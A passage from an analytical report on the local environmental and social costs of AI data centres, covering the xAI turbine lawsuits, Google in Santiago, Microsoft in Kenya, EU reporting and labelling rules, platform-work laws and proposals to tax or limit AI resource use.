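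| Qiang and colleagues, from turbine types and running times | 216 |
| Qiang and colleagues, from gas deliveries | 181 to 309 |
| Gauld and colleagues, before correction | 489 |
| Gauld and colleagues, after correction | 870 |

The lower figures look more plausible. Even if every turbine without SCR had run at full power all the time, 870 kilograms an hour would imply about twice the emissions per unit of electricity that Qiang and colleagues estimated, and their estimate roughly matches exhaust tests on similar machines. Continuous monitors on the turbines could show which estimate is right, but the state did not require them. On either estimate, the temporary fleet emitted several times what the permanent plant may emit. If the higher estimate is right, the number of early deaths would also be roughly four times as high.

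Qiang and colleagues also explain why a regulator might not require selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Over 30 years, fitting SCR to a new turbine prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost. But it costs more than it saves if the regulator counts only the short time a turbine spends at one site, or only the damage within the regulator's own state. Mississippi's exemption treated each turbine as temporary, and most of the modelled deaths occur in other states.

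Qiang and colleagues compared Southaven with 655 other urban locations in the United States, chosen regardless of whether anyone had complained, and its increase was the most unusual of all. This comparison partly overcomes the bias in press reports, though satellites can't detect noise or a falling water table. Most data centres take their power from the grid, so the pollution occurs at power stations elsewhere. But Southaven may become less unusual, because gas-fired capacity planned to power American data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts.

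### The Southaven lawsuits

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce its rules in court. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. According to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), residents have brought a separate class action about noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes. Gaffney describes a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle, and a family with a $500 monthly mortgage who do not think they can afford to move.

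xAI had powerful support. The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a senior Pentagon official all asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. The department argued that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that it also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit.

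On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the state had told xAI that they were exempt, but held that the state's view did not bind the court. The case continues, and the court has not yet decided on penalties.

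Under a state order of July 2026, xAI agreed to start retiring the 69 turbines on 18 August. Rozier (2026) notes in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, however, that some may run for up to five months past their original deadline.

An ordinary environmental law covered this pollution and a judge applied it, as defenders of voluntary frameworks can point out. But the ruling came more than a year after the first turbines arrived, and only because a private organisation sued after the state had granted an exemption. xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence a month before the ruling, but the Accord does not cover air pollution.

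### Google's plans for water in Santiago

In early 2020, Google received permission for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. According to Semafor, it planned to cool the site with up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day during a severe drought. At that rate, the data centre would have used about 2.8 billion litres a year, close to what Meta consumed directly across its whole business in 2024. This figure is a planned maximum, as Google never built the data centre.

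In December 2020, the municipality and a group of 14 residents challenged the permit before an environmental court. Google then said it would cool the servers with air and not use its three wells. Climate Case Chart, a database of lawsuits, records that the municipality and 13 of the residents withdrew as a result, leaving one resident to continue the case.

That resident's persistence mattered because the permit still rested on an assessment of the water-cooled design. In February 2024 the court partly reversed the permit. The judges found that the assessment had not ruled out serious harm to the aquifer, and ordered the authorities to consider how climate change might affect the water supply. Later that year Google withdrew the application. According to Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact*, the company said it would start again with a different cooling system. CBS News reported that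 it would keep the same site but gave no timetable. *Chilean activists block Google AI data center* (Grüner and Abril, 2025) still described the project as halted in November 2025.

This is the clearest case of local harm being prevented. Protest and litigation came before the design change, so they probably caused it, though Google's environmental policies may have made it easier for the company to agree. Air cooling would have shifted part of the environmental impact from the aquifer to the grid, which is probably a good trade-off in a drought. The court's order also required the authorities to examine the water supply whatever the company said about its plans, which Google's promise could not do.

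### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria in Kenya's Rift Valley. It was to run on geothermal power and provide cloud services across East Africa. The first phase, due to open in 2026, would need 100 megawatts, and the site might eventually grow to a gigawatt.

Microsoft's $1 billion data centre project in Kenya has stalled, but no official has announced its cancellation. Global Finance describes it as abandoned, and Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) refers to its suspension. Kenyan officials deny both. A senior official at the information ministry said that talks were continuing, and the government's technology envoy denied that anyone had suspended the project (Kimani, 2026, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*). In September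 2026, the headline of *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project".

President William Ruto blamed the electricity supply, saying that switching on the data centre would mean cutting off half the country. That is roughly fair for the full gigawatt, which is about a third of Kenya's generating capacity and 40 per cent of the peak demand reported in January 2026. It does not explain why the first phase failed to start, because that phase was only 100 megawatts, about 3 per cent of capacity. Still, even a small addition is difficult for a grid that already cuts off some customers in the evening.

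Money is a better explanation for the first phase. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* cites a Bloomberg report that the government did not agree to the guaranteed annual capacity payments Microsoft wanted. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) similarly reports officials as saying Kenya's Treasury never approved the necessary funding. Ruto also had a political reason to emphasise electricity, since he was using the project to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure plan.

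In Kenya, the important objections came from inside the government. Because the Treasury was reluctant, the country avoided a long financial commitment, and its households perhaps avoided more power cuts, but Kenya also lost a large investment. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard covers matters such as fairness and privacy, and would not have helped either side decide who should pay for a power station.

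### Tax revenue and jobs

Property tax is the best-documented local benefit. xAI paid Shelby County, which includes Memphis, $12.5 million for 2025, and the county expects almost $28 million once Colossus 2 is on the tax rolls, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*. City taxes should bring the total above $30 million. But the newspaper's *Here’s what xAI will pay in property taxes* says the bill is much lower than xAI's reported investment would imply. Memphis's mayor had said the company would receive no incentives and pay in full.

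These sums are large enough to matter to a county. Subtracting them from Qiang and colleagues' $49 million estimate of the yearly health damage would be a mistake, though, because tax revenue is money a county can spend, while the $49 million is a value placed on lives cut short. The taxes and the damage also fall in different places, since Southaven's residents live with the noise but Shelby County taxes Colossus 2. Southaven's own gains depend mainly on the new data centre the governor announced.

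The evidence on jobs is weaker. Memphis's utility spoke of 300 jobs at the first site, but NPR (2024) could not establish whether they would be permanent. For comparison, Microsoft said it employed about 50 people at each of its data centres. *Imported talent, local pollution*, from the critical newsletter Oligarch Watch, reports that xAI had fallen well short of its hiring plans by the end of 2024, and that neither the company nor the local chamber of commerce would give current figures. Building a data centre takes many more workers than running one, but most of those jobs end when the building opens. A council comparing offers should therefore ask for separate figures for construction and permanent jobs, and for the number that will go to local people.

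### Promises to protect bills and water

Data centres can raise other people's power bills even if they pay for all the electricity they use. A utility that builds power lines for a new data centre usually recovers the cost from all its customers over decades. If the data centre closes early or uses less than it forecast, households may have to pay the rest.

Companies responded to this complaint in 2026. In January, Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to return more water to local supplies than it takes. In March, several companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to supply or pay for the new power they need and to cover the cost of grid upgrades.

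These pledges do better on the first of the four questions than most responsible AI frameworks, because they identify a specific cost and the people who would otherwise bear it. They also specify who should pay. But households can't enforce them. The pledges become binding only when a company signs a contract with a utility or a regulator writes the terms into the utility's rates, for example by making a data centre pay for the capacity it reserves even if that capacity goes unused. The regulator can then check the payments, though outsiders may not be able to see the contract if it is confidential.

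It is harder to tell whether the pledges reduce bills, because fuel prices and storm repairs also affect what households pay. Good evidence would come from comparing households' rates with what those rates would have been without the data centre.

Southaven also shows the danger of judging a data centre only by its effect on electricity bills. A company that generates its own power puts less strain on the grid, and could truthfully say it had protected other customers from higher bills even while its turbines polluted their air.

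xAI's promise about water in Memphis has fared badly so far. The company planned a plant to recycle wastewater, which would have reduced the demand on the city's drinking water. It put the project on hold in 2026, according to E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said that it would build the plant after finishing its second data centre. Haley Gentry, a water law specialist at Tulane University, pointed out that without a legal commitment, it is "anyone's guess" whether construction will continue. A condition in the data centre's building permit could have required xAI to finish the recycling plant before it switched on the servers.

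## What binding rules have achieved

Few binding rules written specifically for AI or data centres have as much force as a condition in a building permit. The environmental rules mostly require companies to report what they use, without limiting how much they use. Some labour laws for platform workers are stricter, since they set minimum pay and limit hours, but they mainly protect couriers and drivers. Nearly all these rules are less than three years old, and there is no good evidence yet that any of them has reduced energy use, water use or harm to workers.

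### Energy records under the EU's AI Act

A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to keep technical documentation about it. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the required contents, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A company that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing power it used. Water, emissions and minerals are not on the list. Companies must also record how they obtained and selected their training data. This might reveal a labelling contractor, but companies don't have to record what the contractor pays its workers.

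The annex doesn't specify whether the energy figure covers only training or also the use of the model. The difference is large because most of AI's energy is used to run finished models. A technical standard could settle this, but according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the standards are not yet available, so the detailed requirements remain undefined.

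Few people can see the figure, because the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the documentation only on request (European Commission, *Article 53*). The Commission can also demand further information to check compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and under its transparency chapter, national authorities send their requests through the AI Office (European Commission, 2025).

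Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of information, listed in the AI Act's *Annex XII*, which does not include energy use. The firm that supplies the retailer's chatbot therefore has no right to the figure, and neither do the retailer and the public. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risks. Outsiders can run an open model on their own machines and measure the electricity it uses, which limits the harm from this exemption.

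These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them. The Act requires developers to record their energy use but does not limit it. It leaves reduction to voluntary codes of conduct, which the Bundesnetzagentur says cover ways to assess and minimise AI's environmental impact. The regulator adds that these codes should have clear objectives and indicators.

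### Reporting by data centres

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive covers more of AI's environmental impact than the AI Act does. Under the directive, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report energy consumption, water use, waste heat and renewable energy, among other things, to a European database each year. Operators must also keep a record of their measuring devices for ten years. The first reporting deadline was 15 September 2024.

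Most facilities with a duty to report did not take part in the first round. About 770 did, or about 36 per cent of an estimated total of more than 2,000, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Commission considered only 80 per cent of the reported data accurate and reliable, according to Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026). The second round has not solved these problems, and Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that disputes over confidentiality compromised it.

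A 36 per cent reporting rate is poor for a binding rule, though new reporting systems often start badly, and some small operators may not have known about this one. The rate is also approximate, because the Commission had to estimate how many data centres qualified. The missing facilities may be small ones that use little electricity, in which case the database covers more than 36 per cent of the sector's consumption.

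The low response also makes the results hard to interpret. The 87 per cent renewable share in IIR's headline covers only the data centres that reported, and operators with good figures had more reason to report. The figure is also market-based, which means operators can count certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere.

### Who can see the figures

The public can see only national and EU totals. Governments can see the reports from data centres in their own countries, and the Commission can see all of them, but Article 5 of the regulation requires both to keep figures for individual sites confidential. Residents near a data centre in Frankfurt can look up the total water use of Germany's reporting data centres, but that figure is little help in a dispute over the local supply.

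Schmidt and Joyner traced how this clause entered the law. The first draft, from December 2023, provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article classifying all data on individual sites as confidential. The final text, published that March, contained the article almost word for word. An EU official replied that the Commission had received many comments and, as usual, adopted a text that reflected them.

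The timing and wording are strong evidence that the companies shaped the clause, but weaker evidence that companies control the process generally. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by British barristers, notes that the Commission rejected other changes Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted, and that it received more than a hundred submissions.

Microsoft defended secrecy mainly by arguing that competitors could use figures on electricity and data traffic to find the busiest markets, and that attackers could use a site's bandwidth to work out how much traffic would disable it. These are reasonable grounds for withholding traffic data, but not for keeping a town from knowing how many litres a data centre took from its water supply last year. Microsoft has since begun to publish electricity use and water withdrawals for individual sites, so it evidently considers some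 of this information safe to release.

The clause may also be unlawful. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives people a right to environmental information, and a public authority that refuses a request must weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. Landmark Chambers cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that authorities must do this case by case, and a decision against Slovakia, which had declared whole categories of nuclear information secret. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the data centre clause could breach EU transparency rules. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

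People close to the Commission also told Schmidt and Joyner, in defence of the clause, that operators might stop reporting if the Commission published their figures. But almost two-thirds of operators failed to report even with a guarantee of secrecy. A fine for not reporting would deal with that problem more directly.

### Labels without limits

The next stage is a public label for each data centre, like the energy labels on refrigerators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) appeared on 21 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the Parliament and the member states then had two months to examine it, and the first labels should follow in 2027.

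Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the scheme as it stood in July. Each data centre receives two grades from A to G:

- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. An A requires 1.15 or less, and a G means more than 1.90.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water the site takes in, divided by the energy its computers use. An A requires no more than 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, and a G means more than 1 litre.

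The energy and water grades are both based on ratios, so a data centre can grow without losing its grade. A data centre with 10 megawatts of computers and a PUE of 1.6 draws 16 megawatts. One with 100 megawatts of computers and a PUE of 1.15 gets an A but draws 115 megawatts, about seven times as much. If its computers ran at full power all year, it could also take in 88 million litres of water and still get an A for water. The grades do not cover the water used by power stations or whether the chips use their electricity for useful work.

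Residents would still learn more from the label than they can now. In March, the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) made an exception to the secrecy clause for information on the label. The indicators Linklaters describes also include a site's energy source and whether the site is ready to supply waste heat, but not its total electricity or water use. Operators supply the data themselves. The Commission will consider partial auditing when it reviews the scheme, by the end of 2028.

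The Commission calculates that moving from a PUE of 1.6, about the European average, to 1.2 would cut a data centre's electricity consumption by 25 per cent. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* reports a projection that EU data centre capacity will grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 gigawatts in 2030. Even if every site made the full 25 per cent saving, total consumption would rise by about 75 per cent, assuming electricity use otherwise grew in line with capacity.

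The scheme contains no minimum standard. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to propose one in 2027. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls such standards premature and potentially harmful, partly because water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse affect one another. The trade-off is real, but the trade association's opposition to a binding efficiency rule is evidence against the idea that companies readily accept efficiency rules and resist only limits on totals.

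### What the omnibus laws delayed or removed

In 2026 the EU also weakened or postponed several rules through two packages of amendments called omnibus laws. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July, kept the AI Act's duty to document energy use but postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software that recruits workers, allocates their tasks or monitors their performance. Employers and suppliers now have until December 2027 to comply with rules that would have applied from August 2026, such as human oversight and notice to workers. The Digital Omnibus therefore affects algorithmic management more than any other harm in this dispute.

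The other package cut back laws on sustainability reporting and supply chains. From July 2029, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require large companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment among their suppliers. It is the closest thing in EU law to a binding version of the OECD's guidance. As amended, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. Legislators removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and the common EU rules on when victims can sue for damages.

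The largest American developers earn enough in Europe to remain covered, so from 2029 a firm like Meta should have to examine conditions at its labelling contractors in Nairobi. A data worker who is harmed will have to claim compensation under the law of a particular member state. The same package greatly reduced the number of companies that must publish sustainability reports. According to the interviews with companies that had adopted AI, those reporting rules had done more for environmental disclosure than the AI Act had.

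### Green claims about AI

EU consumer law is a more immediate way to challenge what companies say about AI and the environment. Verfassungsblog's *Contesting Big Tech's AI Greenwashing* (2026), by the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Barrie Sander, explains how. A long-standing directive bans claims and omissions that would mislead an average consumer into a decision. A 2024 directive, which member states had to apply by September 2026, adds practices that are unlawful without any proof that they would affect a consumer's decision:

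- describing a product as "green" or "eco-friendly" without being able to demonstrate excellent environmental performance
- making a claim about a whole product or business that is true only of part of it
- claiming on the basis of carbon offsets that a product is carbon neutral

A company that advertised its chatbot as "carbon neutral" on the basis of purchased offsets would break the last of these rules. A promise that the whole company will be carbon neutral falls under the general ban on misleading claims. The 2024 directive also requires companies to back promises about future environmental performance with a detailed, realistic plan that an independent expert regularly checks. Microsoft would need such a plan if it used its 2030 target to sell software to European consumers.

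The law covers only claims connected with selling to consumers, so it excludes sustainability reports written for investors and advertising to other businesses. A French court found that the oil company TotalEnergies misled consumers with claims on its website about its net-zero ambitions, because it was still developing new oil and gas fields. The court held that the company's press statements and general social media posts fell outside the law because they were not related to consumer sales. A Dutch court found that the airline KLM's claims could mislead because they were vague and unsupported, even if they were not strictly untrue.

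Neither case concerned AI, and Griffin and Sander give no example of a greenwashing case against an AI company. But an advertisement for a video generator could break the rule against claims about a whole that are true only of a part if it said that "AI" helps the climate and based this on evidence about a wind forecast. Amazon's claim about its e-reader would be harder to challenge, because it covered only the recycled cobalt in the battery.

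Someone who sued successfully would usually win an order making the company withdraw its environmental claim, and perhaps modest damages. The company could still use as much electricity as before. It could also comply by saying less about the environment, which would protect consumers from false claims but leave them with less information. The main benefit might be indirect, if publicity or fear of a lawsuit persuaded companies to measure their environmental impact before advertising.

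### American laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American state laws on the most advanced models. Their core duties concern catastrophic risk and safety incidents, and none requires developers to limit or report AI's effects on the environment or workers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a model's behaviour or misuse. The early deaths that researchers attribute to xAI's turbines would not qualify, because their cause would be a power supply rather than a model's behaviour or misuse.

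SB 53 also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but an engineer who objected to a data centre's water use would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Act lists sustainability among the aims of a proposed public computing cluster, but this places no duty on private developers.

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, a stronger check than most voluntary frameworks have, but the auditors will look for dangers other than environmental and social costs.

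Defenders of narrow AI laws can reasonably say that water use belongs in a separate statute. California's legislature passed a separate bill, AB 93, that would have made data centres report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53.

### Viet Nam, Mexico, Uruguay and platform work

Viet Nam has set the kind of efficiency limit that the EU is still discussing. According to Adams and colleagues, a January 2024 decision by its prime minister requires new data centres to have a PUE below 1.4. A centre whose computers use 10 megawatts must therefore draw less than 14 in total. The limit is precise, but it exempts existing sites, doesn't cap the size of new ones, and has no direct effect on water use. Adams and colleagues provide no measurements of how Vietnamese data centres have performed under the rule.

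Mexico and Uruguay have regulated the software that manages platform workers. Mexico's labour law now requires platforms to explain how their algorithms assign work, including the effect of customer ratings and the factors that determine how often and how fast people work. This helps couriers understand why they have stopped receiving orders, but an explanation alone does not restore their work.

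Uruguay's Law 20.396, passed in February 2025, goes further by giving platform workers minimum pay, limits on working time, accident cover and access to social security, even if they are legally self-employed. Platforms must disclose their automated monitoring and explain in writing any automated decision that affects a worker's conditions, including dismissal. Workers may also organise and bargain collectively. Of all the rules in this section, this one deals most directly with a social cost of AI, because it requires platforms to pay a minimum and limit hours.

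These laws help far fewer data workers. Mexico's law covers services that require the worker to be physically present, and Uruguay's covers deliveries and passenger transport, so neither protects someone who labels images at home. The EU's Platform Work Directive does include online work. It requires human oversight of automated decisions and bars platforms from leaving dismissals to software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so it is too early to look for results. The directive also protects only people who work inside the EU.

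An international convention could cover workers in Kenya or the Philippines. In June 2025 the members of the International Labour Organization (ILO) decided that its new standards on platform work should be a binding convention with an accompanying recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and normally take effect a year after the second ratification. The ILO's work therefore can't yet have changed any platform's legal duties, and countries that compete for outsourced work may hesitate to ratify.

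### The four questions applied

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Cost named | Duty | Outside check | Cost reduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Energy | Developers keep a record | Authorities, on request | No evidence yet |
| EU data centre reporting | In force | Energy, water, waste heat | Operators report each year | Authorities see each site; no required audit | No evidence yet; 36% reported in the first round |
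| EU consumer law | In force | Misleading green claims | Companies that sell to consumers | Courts and consumer authorities | Could change claims, not resource use |
| EU due diligence directive | Applies from 2029 | Harm to people and the environment among suppliers | Very large companies | National authorities | Too early |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | California's in force; the others from January 2027 | None of these costs | None for these costs | None for these costs | Not their purpose |
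| Viet Nam's PUE limit | In force | Electricity, as a ratio | Builders of new data centres | The state | No evidence yet |
| Mexico's platform law | In force | Unexplained algorithmic management | Platforms explain it | Labour authorities | No evidence yet |
| Uruguay's platform law | In force | Low pay, long hours, algorithmic management | Platforms meet minimum standards | Labour authorities and unions | No evidence yet |

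Binding rules are clearly better than voluntary frameworks at defining duties and how compliance is checked. Each law that names an environmental or social cost also specifies who must act on it, which many voluntary frameworks fail to do. But a legal duty to report a cost may not reduce it.

General laws have a better record than these specialised ones, as the court cases in Santiago and Nairobi showed, but they depend on someone having the time and money to sue.

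### Why comparing countries doesn't settle it

Binding rules and implementation are both more common in richer countries than in developing ones, but the data from Adams and colleagues don't establish that the rules cause the implementation. In richer countries, binding rules cover 58 per cent of the cases in which a policy topic has a framework, and 66 per cent of cases show evidence of implementation. In developing countries the figures are 22 and 45 per cent. Richer countries also have more inspectors, better-funded courts and more public records, any of which could explain the difference in implementation. "Implementation" here means any government action, including holding a workshop.

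The countries are not independent examples either, because many of them share one law. The EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that the index has recorded since its first edition. A government may also pass a strict water law because data centres are already straining its rivers, which would make strict laws appear to go with high water use. And if a strict law causes a developer to move to another country, the first country's figures improve while the total stays the same.

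Comparisons within a country would be more informative. The EU's reporting duty starts at 500 kilowatts, so a researcher with access to electricity and water bills could compare data centres just above the threshold with those just below it. In Viet Nam, researchers could compare sites planned shortly before the 2024 decision with those planned shortly after. If EU member states introduce the platform rules at different times, researchers could track workers' pay and hours in each country before and after the change. These comparisons all require data on individual sites or workers, which the EU's secrecy clause withholds.

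### A voluntary code that hardened, and a principle that did not

The European Code of Conduct for energy efficiency in data centres is an example of soft law that prepared the way for a binding rule. The Commission launched it in 2008 as a voluntary scheme. Operators who joined agreed to follow good practices and submit data on their energy use. When the European Commission (2023) drafted the reporting regulation, it listed the Code among the relevant initiatives. The final regulation made annual reporting compulsory for every data centre above the threshold, and the Code is also among the sources for the labels.

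The list also includes technical standards and, by 2026, French and German laws, so the Code was one of several influences. The process took 16 years, and only part of the Code became law. Operators must now measure and report, but the Energy Efficiency Directive only requires governments to encourage large data centres to follow the Code's good practices, which are the part that would save energy.

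The AI Act is the opposite example. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Human oversight, technical robustness and transparency were among them, and became detailed legal duties for high-risk systems. Another was "societal and environmental well-being", under which the group recommended examining the energy used in training. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a text that would also have required developers of large models to reduce their use of energy and other resources. The final law kept the duty to document energy use but left reduction to voluntary codes.

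All seven requirements came from the same group and the same document, and none was legally binding. The negotiations that followed, rather than soft law itself, must therefore explain why they fared differently. A voluntary principle can give legislators wording and a starting point, as the data centre code did, but that did not protect the environmental requirement once governments and Parliament had to agree on which duties to keep.

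## Proposals to limit certain AI systems or business models

Most binding rules on AI's environmental costs require companies to record the resources they use but don't limit that use. Other proposals would restrict the size of data centres, the purposes for which customers may buy AI, or the ownership of the companies that make it. They range from having engineers ask a question at the start of a project to abandoning very large-scale computing. Of these proposals, governments and voters have tried only data centre moratoriums on any scale, mostly in the United States and mostly since the spring of 2026.

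| Proposal | Who decides | What they measure | Threshold | Enforcement | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of need (frugal AI) | The organisation that wants the system | Whether a simpler tool would do | Its own judgement | None, unless a buyer writes the test into a contract | Sellers of large models |
| Assessment before release | A regulator | Life-cycle damage and social benefit | Damage out of proportion to benefit | Refusal of permission | Developers, especially small ones |
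| Taxes | Legislators | Tokens, computing time, electricity or water | None; every unit has a price | Tax audits | Data centre operators and their customers |
| Caps | Governments, grid and water authorities | Megawatts, kilowatt-hours or litres | A fixed total | Meters and refused connections | Late applicants |
| Moratoria | Governors, legislators, councils or voters | Usually a project's power demand | 20 or 50 megawatts in two American states | Refused permits | Developers, builders, towns that want the tax revenue |
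| Bans on some uses | Legislators, or suppliers by choice | The purpose of a contract | Any forbidden purpose | Disclosure and fines | The banned customers and their suppliers |
| Curbs on growth-dependent business models | Consumer regulators, tax authorities | Product features, prices, profits | For example, profits above a normal level | Fines and taxes | Investors, users of cheap services |
| Common ownership | Members, workers or states | Whether the service meets its owners' aims | None fixed | Votes and charters | Present shareholders |
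| Decomputing | Workers and communities | Whether people want the system at all | Their refusal | Strikes, boycotts, local votes | AI companies, people who value their products |

Most of these proposals deal with energy and water. The people who label data for AI systems would need separate rules on wages and contracts, because a cap on a data centre's electricity would not raise their pay.

### Asking whether a task needs AI

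In June 2024, AFNOR, France's national standards body, published a specification that gave frugal AI a semi-official definition. A frugal AI service must meet three conditions. Someone must have shown that the task needs AI and that a method using fewer resources would not work. The developer, supplier and customer must all follow good practices that reduce environmental damage. They must also have questioned the need for the service, with the aim of staying within planetary boundaries, which are scientists' estimates of how much disturbance the Earth's natural systems can safely absorb.

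The specification is voluntary, and the organisation that wants a system decides for itself whether it needs one. A public body could make the test stricter by asking every contract bidder to price a version without AI.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society, quotes a biodiversity data specialist who likens needless AI to "shooting at sparrows with cannons". The specialist sees no reason to run an AI query that takes ten times as much energy as an ordinary statistical one and adds little.

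Frugality can also mean accepting a slightly worse result. Suppose a museum wants to label its old photographs. A small model gets 94 in 100 right, and a large one gets 96 right but uses 20 times as much electricity. An efficiency expert would look for a way to run the large model on less electricity. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, would prefer the museum to start by asking "what's good enough?", and the small model may well be good enough for this task.

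They support this with system dynamics, a method of diagramming how the parts of a system reinforce or restrain one another. When electricity runs short, AI companies build or buy more supply. That relieves the shortage, but it also encourages larger models and draws attention away from using less. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will do 5,000 times as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1 did in 2024. The runs would need 24 times less power for a given amount of computation, so they would draw about 200 times as much power. Part of the saving comes from running for three times as long, which does not reduce total electricity use, so that total would be about 625 times as high.

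In the paper's diagrams, a power shortage slows the companies down but a polluted river does not, because the pollution harms someone else. This explains well why growth might continue past the point where it does more harm than good. However, the diagrams don't show how strong each effect is, and two of the barriers the paper describes, diminishing returns and a shortage of training data, have not stopped models from improving since it was published. If anything, this makes deliberate limits more important, because growth is unlikely to stop by itself.

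### Assessment before release

Schön and colleagues propose a compulsory assessment before any model release, large-scale deployment, or major infrastructure expansion. A life-cycle assessment would add up the damage from mining to disposal. A proportionality test would then weigh that damage, and any injustice in who bears it, against the benefit to society. Independent verifiers would replace self-reporting. If a regulator ran the test, it could refuse permission, which no one outside the company can do under a voluntary framework.

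Schön and colleagues do not set a threshold, and setting one is difficult. A regulator can compare the water that a leak detector saves with the water it uses. But a general-purpose model may write advertisements for one customer and help another design a drug, and nobody knows at release how much it will be used for each. The test therefore suits particular deployments and data centres better than models.

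Schön and colleagues' own interviews about waste-sorting robots show a further problem with assessing AI systems before release. A robotics researcher told them that recycling plants had expected far more than the robots could do, and could learn the real effect only by testing them on site for some time. A model that the researcher's team trained at one American plant failed at another nearby. An assessment before release would have relied on the seller's claims, so a regulator would need to repeat it after a year or two.

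The interviews also support the demand for independent checks. An engineer at a waste robotics company warned that someone could sell a scanner that reports all the waste a plant burns as unrecyclable, even when it isn't, because the plant's owner wants that result. Schön and colleagues present the views of these two interviewees only as illustrations.

Supporters of limits regard uncertainty about AI's wider effects as a reason for caution, because decisions made now may last for decades. But delay can also do harm if the system would have found leaks or treated patients. Compulsory assessment may also give an advantage to the largest developers, which can afford dedicated staff to write the documents. Exempting small models would reduce that advantage but give companies a reason to keep their models just under the size limit.

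### Taxing the damage

A tax leaves the decision to build with the company but makes it pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for such a tax: it can discourage the harm, compensate the people who suffer it and pay for regulators. They consider three things a government could tax:

- tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, which would cover everyday use but miss most training
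- computing time that customers buy from a data centre, which would cover training too, but which a company could avoid by building its own data centre
- the electricity and water that a data centre uses, which utilities already meter

Faivre and Cen don't recommend one proposal over the others. For environmental costs, the tax on electricity and water looks best, because it targets the damage most directly and doesn't require a legal definition of AI. The rate should vary by region, because a single national rate on water would be too low in dry regions and too high in wet ones.

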